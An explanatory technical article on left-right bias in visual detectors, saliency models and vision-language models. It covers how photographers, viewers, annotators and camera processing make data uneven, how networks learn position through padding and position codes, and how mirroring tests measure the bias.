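# Left-right bias in visual detectors and saliency models: how uneven training data causes it, and how to measure and correct it

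## What does it mean for a visual detector to prefer one side of an image?

Computer vision models can find the objects in a photograph or predict which parts of it people will look at. They are trained on large collections of pictures labeled by people, and the labels are not spread evenly across the frame. A model can learn this unevenness and then favor one side of the image.

A wide photograph shows one face near the left edge and one near the right, equally large, sharp and well lit, with only wall between them. A website needs a square preview, which has room for only one face. The cropping program uses a model to score every part of the picture and places the square around the highest score, so one person is cut out. If the left face stays, either the face itself or its position may have earned the higher score. Mirroring the photograph helps to separate these explanations. A model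 that responds to the face keeps the same person, who now appears on the right, while a model that responds to position keeps whoever is on the left. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe a cropping tool that used this highest-score rule, although they compared groups of people rather than sides of the frame.

### What the models take in and give out

A detector takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes. *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) lists six values for each box: the coordinates of its left, top, right and bottom edges, the class of the object ("dog", "bus") and a confidence score. The detector learns from annotations, which record the correct answer for each image. They contain the same values as predicted boxes, except the confidence score.

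A saliency model also takes in an image, but it outputs a saliency map, which gives each location a score predicting how strongly it draws the human gaze. Its annotations are fixations, the points where an eye tracker recorded viewers' eyes coming to rest. A cropping program typically uses only the highest-scoring point, a rule called argmax. Yee and colleagues note that in pictures of several people, the scores on different individuals usually differ only slightly. A very small advantage for one side can therefore determine the crop.

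The usual accuracy score for detectors is average precision, or AP. An evaluator runs the detector on annotated test images and keeps only the boxes whose confidence exceeds some threshold. A kept box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps an annotated box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines AP as the area under the curve that precision and recall trace as the threshold changes. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the more demanding version used by COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs with 80 object categories, which averages AP over ten overlap requirements, from 0.50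 to 0.95, and then over the categories.

This calculation does not separate left from right. If each side holds the same number of objects, a detector that finds 80% of those on the left and 60% of those on the right has the same overall recall, 70%, as one that finds 70% on both sides.

### Choosing, finding and naming

A model has spatial bias if its output or accuracy depends on where something appears in an image more than the task requires. This definition is broad, so "left bias" can refer to quite different findings.

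One of them is a side preference, the tendency to choose, or score higher, whatever is on one side when the content is equal. The two-face photograph tests for it directly. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to it in vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Each picture showed one 2 among 5s or one 5 among 2s, all the same color and at random angles, and the model had to name the quarter that contained the odd digit. The targets fell about equally often in each quarter, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose a right-hand quarter in 69.4% of trials and a left-hand quarter in 24.8% (the remaining answers named no valid quarter). When the target also differed in color from the other digits, which made it much easier to find, the right-hand share fell to 54.1%.

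A side performance gap is a difference in accuracy between objects on the left and objects on the right. GPT-4o had one in the same experiment. When all the digits were one color, it found 70% of the targets in the upper right quarter and 75% in the lower right, but only 30% in the upper left and 48% in the lower left. Much of this gap was probably due to a preference for naming right-hand quarters, because the model's precision was higher on the left. When it named a left-hand quarter, it was correct 94% of the time for the upper one and 71% for the lower, compared with 58% and 47% on the right. Guessing the right side too often produces this pattern, since the extra guesses hit some right-hand targets by luck and miss many on the left.

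A left-right gap can also appear in tasks that don't involve choosing a side. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) reports a search task in which people pressed one key if a target was present and another if it was absent. They made more errors and responded more slowly when the target was on the left, though the difference in response times disappeared for three-dimensional scenes.

A model can have a separate bias in words, answering "left" (or "right") too often whatever the picture shows. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 383 questions about whether one object lies left or right of another. It answered "left" to 71.0% of them, although "left" was correct for 47.8%. When they removed the horizontal position signal from the model's image encoder, it answered "left" 99.2% of the time. The extra "left" answers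 therefore need not come from information about the left half of the picture. "Left" was always option A, so a habit of choosing the first option may explain part of the result.

A left hand can reach into the right half of the frame, so a preference for the word "right" is different from a preference for the right side of the image. On *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of first-person recordings, 35 of 37 models were more accurate on questions about the right hand than on questions about the left, and accuracy on left-hand questions ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%. A model that answers "right hand" by default would produce such a gap wherever the hands are in the frame.

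Some published figures mix these effects. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models on locating items in screenshots, and 15 of them scored higher when the instruction contained "left of" than when it contained "right of", with a mean gap of 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target's position changes along with the wording, so the gap could come from either. The paper attributes it to Western interfaces putting more of their controls on the left, though its closer analysis found that the models also used the relation word.

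### Left against right, center against border

Center bias is the concentration of objects or fixations near the middle of the image, or a model's reproduction of that pattern. It arises because photographers point the camera at their subject, and Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, call it ubiquitous in visual datasets. To measure its counterpart in detectors, they divide the image into nested rectangular rings and compute AP separately in each. Every ring covers the left and right halves equally, so a detector that did well on the right and badly on the left could still score the same in all of them. Vertical strips, which they also use, would reveal the difference between the two sides.

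A model can have a center bias without a side preference, or the reverse. Let u be the horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and let b(u) be the amount that a model adds to the score of anything at u, regardless of what it is. The scores of two equal faces at −0.8 and 0.8 then differ by b(−0.8) − b(0.8). If b(u) = −u², the model has a strong center bias, but both faces lose the same amount and neither is favored. If b(u) = −0.1u, the left face scores 0.16 higher, but the average of b at the two edges equals its value in the middle, so there is no center bias. Any b(u) is the sum of a symmetric part, [b(u) + b(−u)]/2, which contains any center bias, and a part that changes sign from one side to the other, [b(u) − b(−u)]/2, which contains any side preference. Either part can be zero.

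When the layout is lopsided, a center bias can look like a preference for one side. If the right face moves in to 0.5 and the left face stays where it is, the model with b(u) = −u² scores the right face 0.39 higher. The difference disappears when both faces are equally far from the middle. Both effects can also occur together. *Human-Like Attention?* reports that its participants had a modest advantage for targets near the center as well as difficulty with targets on the left.

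### Mirroring as the standard of neutrality

A model is neutral between the sides if mirroring its input mirrors its output and changes nothing else. In symbols,

f(Mx) = M f(x),

where x is an image, f is the model and M is horizontal mirroring. Researchers call this property flip equivariance. It is one case of a general definition that Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, give for any symmetry: transforming the input must have the same effect as applying a matching transformation to the output.

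What counts as matching depends on the kind of output. For a saliency map, M reverses the order of the columns. For a box in an image of width W, the edges at a and b move to W − b and W − a, while the class and confidence stay the same. Labels that name a side must also swap, so a left eye becomes a right eye. The measure in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* (Yang and Patras, 2015) includes this swap. In a text answer, "left" must become "right", but Qwen2.5-VL-3B often fails to make this change. On 46.0% of the left-right questions of Cui and colleagues, it gave the same answer for the photograph and its mirror image, usually "left". For a model that only names the species of a butterfly, the output should not change, a special case called invariance.

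This standard is natural because mirroring preserves every size, color and distance from the center and swaps only left and right. An equivariant model gives each face in the two-face photograph the same score on either side, so it picks the same person in the original and the mirror image. If a test set contains every image and its mirror image, the model finds exactly as many objects on the left as on the right, because each object appears once on each side. The check needs no annotations. However, mirroring also reverses the objects themselves, so a face in profile looks the other way, and a change in score could come from either position or direction. Swapping two objects without mirroring them can show which one caused the change. The check doesn't detect center bias, because a map that peaks in the middle is its own mirror image.

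If an image is perfectly symmetric, Mx = x, so an equivariant saliency map gives both faces the same score. Argmax must still return a single point, and only a point on the midline would satisfy the equation. A routine that searches each row from the left and keeps the first maximum will always pick the left face, even if the model is unbiased. According to Yee and colleagues, the Twitter tool avoided this problem by cropping to the center whenever the map was almost symmetric.

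Networks are not flip-equivariant by default. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that convolution, the sliding-filter operation at the core of many vision networks, is flip-equivariant when the filter is symmetric, but not for an arbitrary filter. In *Reflection Invariance*, Henderson and Izquierdo (2015) proposed consistency under mirroring as a general measure of quality for vision systems. One of their examples is an online recognizer that labeled a small picture of a rock arch "broken arch" and its mirror image "arch".

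That recognizer was inconsistent, but a single pair of labels cannot show a preference for the left or the right. Yang and Patras had firmer evidence that a program can be inconsistent without preferring a side. They tested two programs that locate body joints, both trained on original and mirrored pictures, on photographs and their mirror images. Average accuracy on the two versions differed by at most about one percentage point. But when they mirrored the second result back, the wrist position typically differed from the first by about 18 to 20% of body size. Such errors can fall in both directions and cancel out, leaving no side preference.

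### Tasks in which the sides rightly differ

A detector should be flip-equivariant only when the correct output for a mirrored image is the mirror of the original output. Text is the clearest exception, because mirrored writing is no longer ordinary writing. In a chest X-ray, the heart normally lies toward the patient's left, so a film that looks mirrored shows either rare anatomy or a handling error. *KS(conf)* (2018) gives another example, telling left-handed from right-handed people. The networks tested in the paper hardly reacted to horizontal flips, which could, according to the paper, make them hard to adapt to such a task.

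Ordinary photographs differ statistically from their mirror images. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell original pictures from mirrored ones. If mirroring left the statistics of photographs unchanged, the network could do no better than 50%. It reached 80% on Instagram pictures of people, and a version trained on pictures without text reached 74%. The clues included which side of a shirt the buttons are on and how people hold a guitar. The first network reached only 59% on a different collection of photographs, so the strength of the effect may depend a good deal on the subject matter.

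A detector that has learned which way guitars usually point may be more accurate on average, but it will be less accurate when the player is left-handed. Whether this counts as a bias depends on the task, and a tester has to decide that before measuring anything. The answer can vary even for a single camera in a car. The detector should find pedestrians equally well on either sidewalk, but the rules for a car in the left lane differ between London and Paris.

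## Why is annotated image data uneven between left and right?

The scene in a photograph may itself be uneven, and each step in turning it into annotated data can make one part of the frame differ from another. A photographer chooses where to point the camera, software converts the sensor readings into an image file, and then annotators draw boxes on the image or viewers look at it in front of an eye tracker. Some of the resulting differences are between left and right, and others are only between the center and the border.

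### Where photographers put the subject

Photographers tend to point the camera at their subject, a habit researchers call photographer's bias. *Psychophysical evaluation of individual low-level feature influences on visual attention* (Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason why fixations cluster at the center in the datasets built for saliency models. In detection datasets, the same habit puts many boxes in the middle and few near the border.

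Central framing does not by itself put more subjects on one side. A consistent left-right difference would also require photographers to share a habit, such as placing off-center subjects on the left. But central framing leaves few examples near the edges, so the counts there can differ by chance. If only 25 of a dataset's 1,000 dogs are near the left or right edge, with 10 on the left and 15 on the right, the model gets 50% more examples near the right edge than near the left, even though the two halves of the frame may hold almost equal numbers of dogs.

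People tend to look toward the middle of an image even when its subject is elsewhere, so framing isn't the only reason fixations collect there. Wolf and Lappe (2021), in *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images*, asked viewers to look at the center of an image, at a salient object in it, or at a marked position halfway between. Early eye movements were biased toward the center regardless of the instruction or the object's position, although the object attracted them more strongly when the two competed. A dataset whose subjects were spread evenly over the frame would therefore probably still have fixations clustered in the middle.

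### Where viewers look first

Viewers also tend to look first at the left side of an image. Psychologists call this pseudoneglect, after neglect, a condition in which people with damage to the right half of the brain overlook things on their left. The bias in healthy people is much milder and favors the left.

Foulsham, Frost and Sage (2018), in *Stable individual differences predict eye movements to the left, but not handedness*, measured the leftward bias in 80 students, half of them left-handed. The students looked at 20 photographs and 20 computer-generated fractal patterns for four seconds each, starting from a mark in the center. For each picture, half the students saw the original and half saw its mirror image, so a lopsided scene could not produce an overall preference. The first saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes, went left in 72% of trials among right-handers and 76% among left-handers.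 Both averages are more than one standard deviation above 50%, a large effect. The share was higher for the fractals (77%) than for the photographs (71%), so the bias does not depend on recognizable objects. Earlier experiments had found 60 to 70%, according to the paper.

The leftward preference fades within a second or two. Chiffi, Diana and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial asymmetries (“pseudoneglect”) in free visual exploration*, showed 60 adults 120 photographs for seven seconds each. They chose photographs whose left and right halves were scored about equally by a saliency algorithm. On average, viewers' gaze leaned left for about 1.5 seconds and then moved to the right, and they spent more time on the right overall. Ossandón, Onat and König (2014), in *Spatial biases in viewing behavior*, also found a marked early bias to the left, followed by a weak bias to the right that lasted several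 seconds.

How much of the early bias ends up in a saliency dataset therefore depends on how long viewers look at each image. The students in Foulsham and colleagues' study made about 13.4 saccades per photograph. If 71% of first saccades go left and later ones land equally often in each half, the left half receives only about 51.6% of all saccades. A dataset that kept only the first second of viewing would contain a much stronger left bias, and one with seven seconds per image might lean slightly to the right.

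The viewers' age may matter too. Chiffi and colleagues found a weaker early left bias in older people. Strauch and Ten Brink (2024) analyzed the gaze of 4,243 museum visitors aged 5 to 65 and found that older visitors looked farther right from the third to the seventh fixation. The correlation between age and gaze position peaked at 0.43, but it was based on the average position at each age, so it is a poor guide to how well age predicts an individual's gaze. All the visitors saw the same asymmetric image, never mirrored, so the researchers draw no conclusion about whether visitors preferred the left overall. The same problem affects any saliency dataset in which viewers saw each photograph only one way around, because extra fixations on the left could come from the viewers' habits or from what the photographs contain.

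### Handedness and reading direction

If right-handedness causes the left bias, a dataset's bias depends on what share of its participants were right-handed. Ossandón and colleagues found the bias in most right-handers but not in left-handers. In one comparison, 62% of first fixations were on the left for the 31 right-handers and 50.9% for the 17 left-handers. Foulsham and colleagues tried to replicate this difference with larger groups and did not find it, which makes handedness an unlikely explanation. Chiffi and colleagues also found no effect of handedness, but theirs was a weak test because 53 of their 60 participants were right-handed.

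Reading direction has more support. In *The dynamic effect of reading direction habit on spatial asymmetry*, Afsari, Ossandón and König (2016) had bilingual people read a short text and then explore photographs. Native readers of right-to-left languages looked more to the left after reading a left-to-right text, and showed a weaker rightward bias after a right-to-left text. Native left-to-right readers who had learned a right-to-left language late in life looked more to the left after reading either kind of text. Left-to-right readers also kept their left bias after reading mirrored text and after following dots that moved from right to left. A lifelong reading habit seems to matter more than the direction the eyes have just moved.

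*Unstable world recent experience affects spatial perception* suggests that the habit is more flexible. In that study, 24 left-to-right readers in Australia paid too much attention to the left and 23 right-to-left readers in Israel paid too much to the right, but a short exercise in mirror reading overrode the difference. The participants made spatial judgments instead of freely exploring photographs, which may explain why mirrored text had an effect here but not in the experiments of Afsari and colleagues.

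Spotorno and Tatler (2025), in *What's left of the leftward bias in scene viewing?*, are more skeptical. They reasoned that if reading had trained the eyes to jump left by default, saccades to the left should be quicker and less accurate than saccades to the right. Participants did start to the left when searching for objects in photographs, but Spotorno and Tatler found no significant effect of reading habits. Their test was indirect, since all 28 participants in the first experiment read only from left to right. Comparing people with different native scripts is more informative. Afsari, Keshava and colleagues (2018), whom Spotorno and Tatler cite, did this in *Interindividual differences among native right-to-left readers and native left-to-right readers* and found more variable horizontal biases among the right-to-left readers.

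Two influences could together explain most of these findings. The right half of the brain dominates spatial attention in most people and draws gaze to the left, while reading habits either strengthen or weaken this pull. If so, fixations collected from readers of Hebrew or Arabic would show a smaller early left bias than those from readers of English, and perhaps none.

### A world that differs from its mirror image

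Photographs would be uneven between left and right even if photographers and viewers had no preference for either side, because text, shirt buttons and traffic rules are not mirror-symmetric. Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much these asymmetries change the statistics of photographs by training a network to detect mirrored images.

Let D(x) be the probability of finding the image x in some large collection, and let T stand for mirroring. The collection is symmetric if

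D(x) = D(Tx)

for every x, that is, if each image is exactly as likely as its mirror image. Developers who add mirrored copies to a training set assume that this holds. Lin and colleagues define visual chirality as the error that the assumption causes.

An object can differ from its mirror image without making a collection of images asymmetric. No rotation turns a left hand into a right hand, but the two appear about equally often in photographs, so hands alone add little asymmetry. Hands holding pencils add more, because most are right hands. Conversely, cars are nearly symmetric, but a collection of car pictures would be strongly asymmetric if photographers photographed them only from the driver's side.

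Lin and colleagues used equal numbers of original and mirrored pictures, so the network's maximum accuracy at telling them apart depends on D, the distribution of the original images. The best possible guesser calls an image x original if D(x) is larger than D(Tx), where Tx is the mirror image of x, and mirrored if D(x) is smaller. It is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is half the sum of |D(x) − D(Tx)| over all images. In a symmetric collection, d is 0 and the maximum accuracy is 50%. If no image occurs in both orientations, d is 1 and the maximum is 100%.

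The training pictures came from a random sample of 700,000 Instagram photographs of people. The network was a ResNet-50, a common design for image classification, already trained to recognize objects. Lin and colleagues tested it on 5,000 other Instagram pictures and on photographs from Flickr, which include landscapes and close-ups as well as people.

| Training pictures | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
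|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels | 92% | 57% |
| All | Random 512 × 512 crop | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Random 512 × 512 crop | 74% | 55% |

An accuracy of 74% implies that d is at least about 0.48 for the cropped Instagram pictures without text. This is a considerable asymmetry, given that people often cannot tell whether a picture is mirrored. The Flickr results are much closer to chance, which shows that the cues the network learned from pictures of people are of limited use elsewhere. Flickr photographs could still be considerably asymmetric, because a network trained on Instagram may miss cues that are common in landscapes.

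To find those cues, the researchers made heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to a correct answer and sorted the text-free test pictures into 500 groups with similar regions. Some groups centered on watches, which people mostly wear on the left wrist. Others centered on shirt pockets or on phones held up to take mirror selfies. One group centered on faces, in which the researchers saw no obvious asymmetry.

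Lin and colleagues also trained a network on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, and it distinguished original images from mirrored ones with 81% accuracy. In a sample they inspected by hand, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way. Gaze-tracking software showed that more than two thirds of the people in the portraits looked more toward the left. The network's accuracy fell to 60% on LFW, an older face collection, so some of the cues it learned may be specific to FFHQ. FFHQ's creators gathered the pictures with a face detector, which Lin and colleagues note may have found faces turned one way more readily than the other, in which case the detector's bias shaped the data used to train later models.

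### Traces of the camera and the file format

Some of the 92% came from image processing, not the scenes. The heatmaps of the network trained on shrunken pictures often highlighted the corners, where there was little to see. This network did much better on Instagram than the one trained on crops, but the advantage did not carry over to Flickr, where it did slightly worse.

Lin and colleagues worked out when processing can leave such traces. Let J be a processing step, for example compression. If

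J(Tx) = T J(x)

for every image, it makes no difference whether the mirroring comes before or after the processing, and a symmetric collection stays symmetric. Two steps that most cameras perform violate this condition at some image sizes.

Demosaicing is one cause of this unevenness. A typical camera sensor measures only one color at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters that repeats every two columns, and software fills in the missing colors. If a row has an even number of pixels, its filters may start with green and end with red, so its mirror image starts with red. A row with an odd number of pixels starts and ends with the same color, and mirroring doesn't change its filter pattern.

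JPEG compression can also make images uneven between left and right. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, starting from the upper left corner. If the width is not a multiple of eight, the blocks along the right edge are incomplete, unlike those along the left.

Random cropping removes either trace on its own, because a mirrored crop then looks like an ordinary crop from a slightly different starting point. It can't remove both together, because the color mosaic is symmetric only about a line through the middle of a pixel column, and the block grid only about a line between two columns. Lin and colleagues checked their theory on random noise, which has no content that could show whether an image has been mirrored. They trained networks to tell noise images from their mirror images after different combinations of demosaicing, compression and cropping, and the theory predicted the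 networks' performance in all six cases.

These processing traces probably don't help a detector much, since detecting that a picture is mirrored doesn't help it find a dog. But they may mean that the 74% accuracy overstates how asymmetric the pictures' content is. Even with random crops, some of the heatmap groups centered on sharp edges, so the researchers suspected that the network was still using the traces.

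### Uneven positions and uneven appearances

The accuracy of a network that detects mirrored images also reflects two kinds of unevenness together, and each biases a detector differently. Positions can be uneven, with objects on one side of the frame more often than the other. Appearances can also be uneven, with objects facing one way more often than the other, wherever they are in the frame.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 bicycles seen from the side. Seventy are in the left half of the frame and 30 in the right, and in each half equal numbers face left and right. A detector trained on these pictures may learn a side preference, meaning that it scores bicycles higher on the left of the frame than on the right, whichever way they face.

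In another dataset, each half of the frame contains 50 bicycles, 35 of which face left. Because the positions are balanced, training doesn't reward the detector for favoring a side. But the dataset has more than twice as many left-facing bicycles as right-facing ones, so the detector may miss the right-facing ones more often in both halves. If two bicycles facing the same way appear on opposite sides of a test image, this detector should score them equally, while the detector trained on uneven positions may score the left one higher.

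Most of the cues that Lin and colleagues identified concern appearance. A watch on the left wrist is evidence against mirroring wherever the person stands. Random cropping also moves people around within the frame, which weakens any evidence from their position. The accuracies of 80% and 74% therefore do not mean that people appear more often on one side of Instagram pictures. Positions can also be seriously imbalanced when accuracy is low. If every picture showed one symmetric vase, on the left in 60% of cases and on the right in 40%, the best possible accuracy at detecting mirroring would be only 60%, but a detector would still be trained on 50% more vases on the left than on the right.

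Position and appearance can also depend on each other. A camera on a car driving in Paris records oncoming cars mainly on the left and from the front. It records cars parked on the right, and cars traveling in the same direction, mostly from behind. A detector could learn to expect fronts on the left even if the dataset had equal numbers of cars on each side and equal numbers of fronts and rears. In London the pattern is reversed. To find this imbalance, a developer would have to count fronts and rears separately on each side, because the total number of boxes on each side would not reveal it. Mirroring half the training images at random removes the imbalance in either city, but it also removes the information about which side traffic keeps to.

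### What annotators can add

Labels can be uneven even when the objects in the images are evenly distributed between left and right. An annotator who labels a crowded street scene from left to right may stop early, because of fatigue or a limit on boxes per image, and leave objects on the right unlabeled. A detector usually treats unlabeled regions as background during training, so it would learn to ignore some of the objects on the right.

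Experiments on attention make it plausible that annotators work from left to right. Foulsham and colleagues cite several in which people started on the left when searching a display or crossing out targets on a page. But people who start on the left don't necessarily miss things on the right. In Chiffi and colleagues' study, viewers spent more of their seven seconds looking at the right, and participants in *Human-Like Attention?* made more errors when targets were on the left. These studies recorded eye movements and keypresses, not annotations, so we can't tell from them how many labels are missing on each side of the images in a dataset.

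Annotators might also place labels slightly too far to one side. When people mark the middle of a line by hand, they tend to mark it a little to the left. If annotators did the same when clicking on the center of an object, every annotated position would be off in the same direction. This error would probably be tiny, and missing labels could do far more damage. In the line test by Chiffi and colleagues, the average mark was too far left by 0.27% of half the line's length, and the uncertainty range included zero. For an object 200 pixels wide, this is about a quarter of a pixel.

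Dataset makers can measure both effects by giving the same images to two groups of annotators and mirroring the images for one group. They can then flip that group's labels back and compare the two sets of labels object by object. If annotators miss pedestrians more often on the right of the screen, in both the original and the mirrored images, the pedestrians' position on the screen is causing the extra misses.

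## How does a network learn where in the image an object usually is?

Uneven training data can bias a model toward one side only if the model can tell the sides apart. A convolutional network can do this because of the edges of the image. Each layer slides small filters (grids of learned weights) across the image and applies the same weights at every position. If a dog moves 50 pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it and otherwise stays the same. Without the effect of the edges, the network would therefore score the dog equally on either side, even if most of the dogs in its training data were on the left.

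### How zero padding marks the border

When a filter three pixels wide is centered on a pixel at the left or right edge of an image, one of its columns falls outside the image. Designers usually solve this with zero padding, which adds a border of zeros around the image. The same filter then responds differently at the edge than in the middle, because part of its input there is padding.

If every pixel in a row has the value 1 and a filter copies each pixel's left neighbor, the output is 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, because the first pixel's left neighbor is zero padding. A second layer with the same filter gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and each further layer moves the boundary one step inward. If the network adds these outputs together, the sum rises steadily from the left edge. A filter that copies the right neighbor does the same from the right edge. A symmetric filter, which weighs both neighbors equally,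 produces the same values at both edges, so it can separate the border from the center but not left from right.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, observed this process by giving a traffic-light detector an all-zero image. The first layer's average output was uniform. The second layer's average output differed only in a one-pixel strip along the borders, and these strips spread inward in later layers. Shrinking the feature maps (the grids of filter responses) speeds up this spread. Many networks halve the resolution five times, after which one step in the feature map covers 32 pixels of the original image.

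Even a tiny network can use the image border to tell where an object is. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter to tell whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner. The patch was identical in both cases, and the network kept only the filter's highest response anywhere in the image, which should have discarded the patch's location. It still classified every image correctly. A filter can do this by responding a little above and to the left of the patch. When the patch is in the top left corner, that response falls outside the image and is lost.

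Kayhan and van Gemert then added black borders of increasing width to test how far inward the effect reaches. ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, could still tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, a standard size for training, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach every part of the image. A network in which each response depended on only 33 × 33 pixels could not tell the corners apart when they were far from the image edge.

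### Reading the horizontal position out of a trained network

These networks had to learn location because their task required it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested networks trained for other purposes. They froze each network's weights and trained a small extra layer to turn its features into the same ramp for every picture, dark on the left and bright on the right. The extra layer had no padding, so it could get position only from the features. The table gives the correlation between its output and the true ramp on ordinary photographs, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order.

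| Source of the features | Correlation with the left-right ramp |
|---|---|
| The image itself, with no network | 0.01 |
| VGG16, trained to name objects | 0.74 |
| The same VGG16 with its padding removed | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152, trained to name objects | 0.93 |
| VGG trained to outline the most striking object | 0.97 |
| VGG trained to label every pixel | 0.98 |

ResNet-152 scored 0.99 on completely black images, so the position information doesn't come from recognizable scenery. Deeper layers contained more position information, with scores rising from 0.10 in VGG16's first block to 0.66 in its fifth. Networks also contained more of it when they were trained on tasks that depend more on location.

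Removing the padding from VGG16 is a rough test, because the network learned its weights with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Position, Padding and Predictions* by training a small network from scratch with each kind of padding. The left-right correlation was 0.41 with zero padding and 0.30 with circular padding, which fills the margin with pixels from the opposite edge. It was about 0.21 with padding that mirrored or repeated nearby pixels, and 0.20 with no padding. Zero padding is therefore an important source of position information but not the only one. Resizing feature maps may be another, because it can shift their content by an amount that depends on the distance from the center.

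Most convolutional networks in use probably have this signal. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that the vast majority of models trained with a fixed padding value probably have units that respond to padding. It also explains that developers have tolerated these units because models that have them score better when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

### Position codes in vision transformers

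A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Attention then updates each token using a weighted average over all the tokens. This average doesn't depend on the tokens' order, so shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs. Designers therefore have to supply each patch's position separately.

The usual method, which *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes, is a learned table with one vector for each patch position. The model adds the matching vector to each token. Cutting a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, so the table has 196 vectors. The vectors for the left and right columns are separate parameters, so training can adjust either without changing the other, and the model doesn't need a border signal to distinguish the sides.

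Some newer models encode only the distance and direction between two patches. RoPE, one way of doing this, rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on each patch's position, so that only the difference between positions affects the comparison. This hides absolute position only partly. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each patch's position from a weighted sum of its features. They used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, so the content gave no clue to the position. For DINOv2, a widely used model with a learned position table, the prediction explained about 80% or more of the variation in both horizontal and vertical position. They also found position information in DINOv3, which uses RoPE. It grew stronger from layer to layer in DINOv3, while in DINOv2 it started out strong and later declined.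 *AutoRASOR* (2026), which compares patches at the edge with those in the center, also reports stronger position effects in the later layers of DINOv3.

The edge of the image is a likely source of the position information in DINOv3's features. A patch in the leftmost column has no patches to its left, so its attention draws on different neighbors, much as a filter at the border reads padding. Pawlowsky and colleagues removed this cue by retraining both models with a position code based only on distance, measured as if opposite edges of the image were joined. The retrained models' features contained less position information.

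Position information can give unrelated things similar features. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found in *INSID3* that DINOv3 features from the left side of one image tend to match features from the left side of another, whatever the images show. The false matches were most common in areas with little content, such as plain backgrounds. They found the effect much weaker in DINOv2, where Pawlowsky and colleagues had detected plenty of position information. The two results are compatible, because position information can be easy to extract from features and still contribute little to their overall similarity.

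A position code doesn't guarantee strong position information in a transformer's output. Pawlowsky and colleagues found much less of it in models trained with labels or captions, such as DeiT and CLIP, than in the DINO models, which learn from images alone.

### Why training rewards a spatial prior

If a network's features encode position, training favors using that information because it lowers the loss. Suppose a detector gives each location a score s and converts it into the probability that an object is there, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Cross-entropy, a common training loss, equals −log p if the annotations mark an object at that location and −log(1 − p) if they don't.

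Let c be the content that the network reads at position u. Among all training examples with the same c and u, let q be the share that contain an object. Their average loss is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of L with respect to s is p − q, so the loss is lowest when p = q. The best score is therefore log[q/(1 − q)], and Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

s(c, u) = log[P(c | object, u) / P(c | no object, u)] + log[π(u) / (1 − π(u))],

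where π(u) is how often the training data have an object at u.

The first part is the log-likelihood ratio of the content, which measures how much more typical the content is of an object than of background. The second part is the spatial prior, which depends only on how often objects occur at that location. It corresponds to b(u), the amount that a biased model adds to any score at u. If objects are equally common at u and at its mirror position −u, the prior is the same at both and creates no side preference, although it can still favor the center. If objects are more common on the left, the detector with the lowest loss scores an object on the left higher than one with equal content at the mirror position on the right.

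The derivative also shows how training reaches this result. Averaged over everything that appears at u, p − q is the detector's predicted frequency of objects there minus the true frequency. If the detector predicts too few objects on the left, training strengthens any feature that marks the left, including a signal from the padding, which raises the scores there until the two frequencies match.

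The first part can also depend on location. In Paris, the front of a car is stronger evidence of oncoming traffic on the left of the road than on the right, so a detector for oncoming cars would weigh the same content differently on the two sides.

A similar formula holds for a saliency model that outputs a probability distribution over image locations and is trained on where viewers looked. If each example has one fixation and the content at each location is independent of the rest, the best log probability at location u is the log-likelihood ratio of the content there plus log π(u), minus a constant for the whole image, where π(u) is the share of fixations that land at u. The saliency map therefore includes the tendency of fixations to cluster near the center.

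Zheng and colleagues describe uneven object density in detector training as formally equivalent to class imbalance, in which some categories have many examples and others have few. In both cases, the more common examples have more influence on training.

### Do real networks use the cue?

The formula gives the best possible score, which a real network may not reach. Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would use location when it didn't need to. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to report which color was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. The network had four convolutional layers with zero padding, and it scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers swapped the heights, accuracy fell to 8.4%, far below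 the 50% that guessing would give. The network had mostly learned to report the height of the blocks instead of the order of their colors.

This bias is between top and bottom, but a network could learn a left-right bias in the same way, since the padding surrounds the image on all sides. Networks that couldn't use location were equally accurate on both sets of test images. One used circular padding and scored 73.7% on each. Another used a margin of zeros wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, and scored 89.7% on each.

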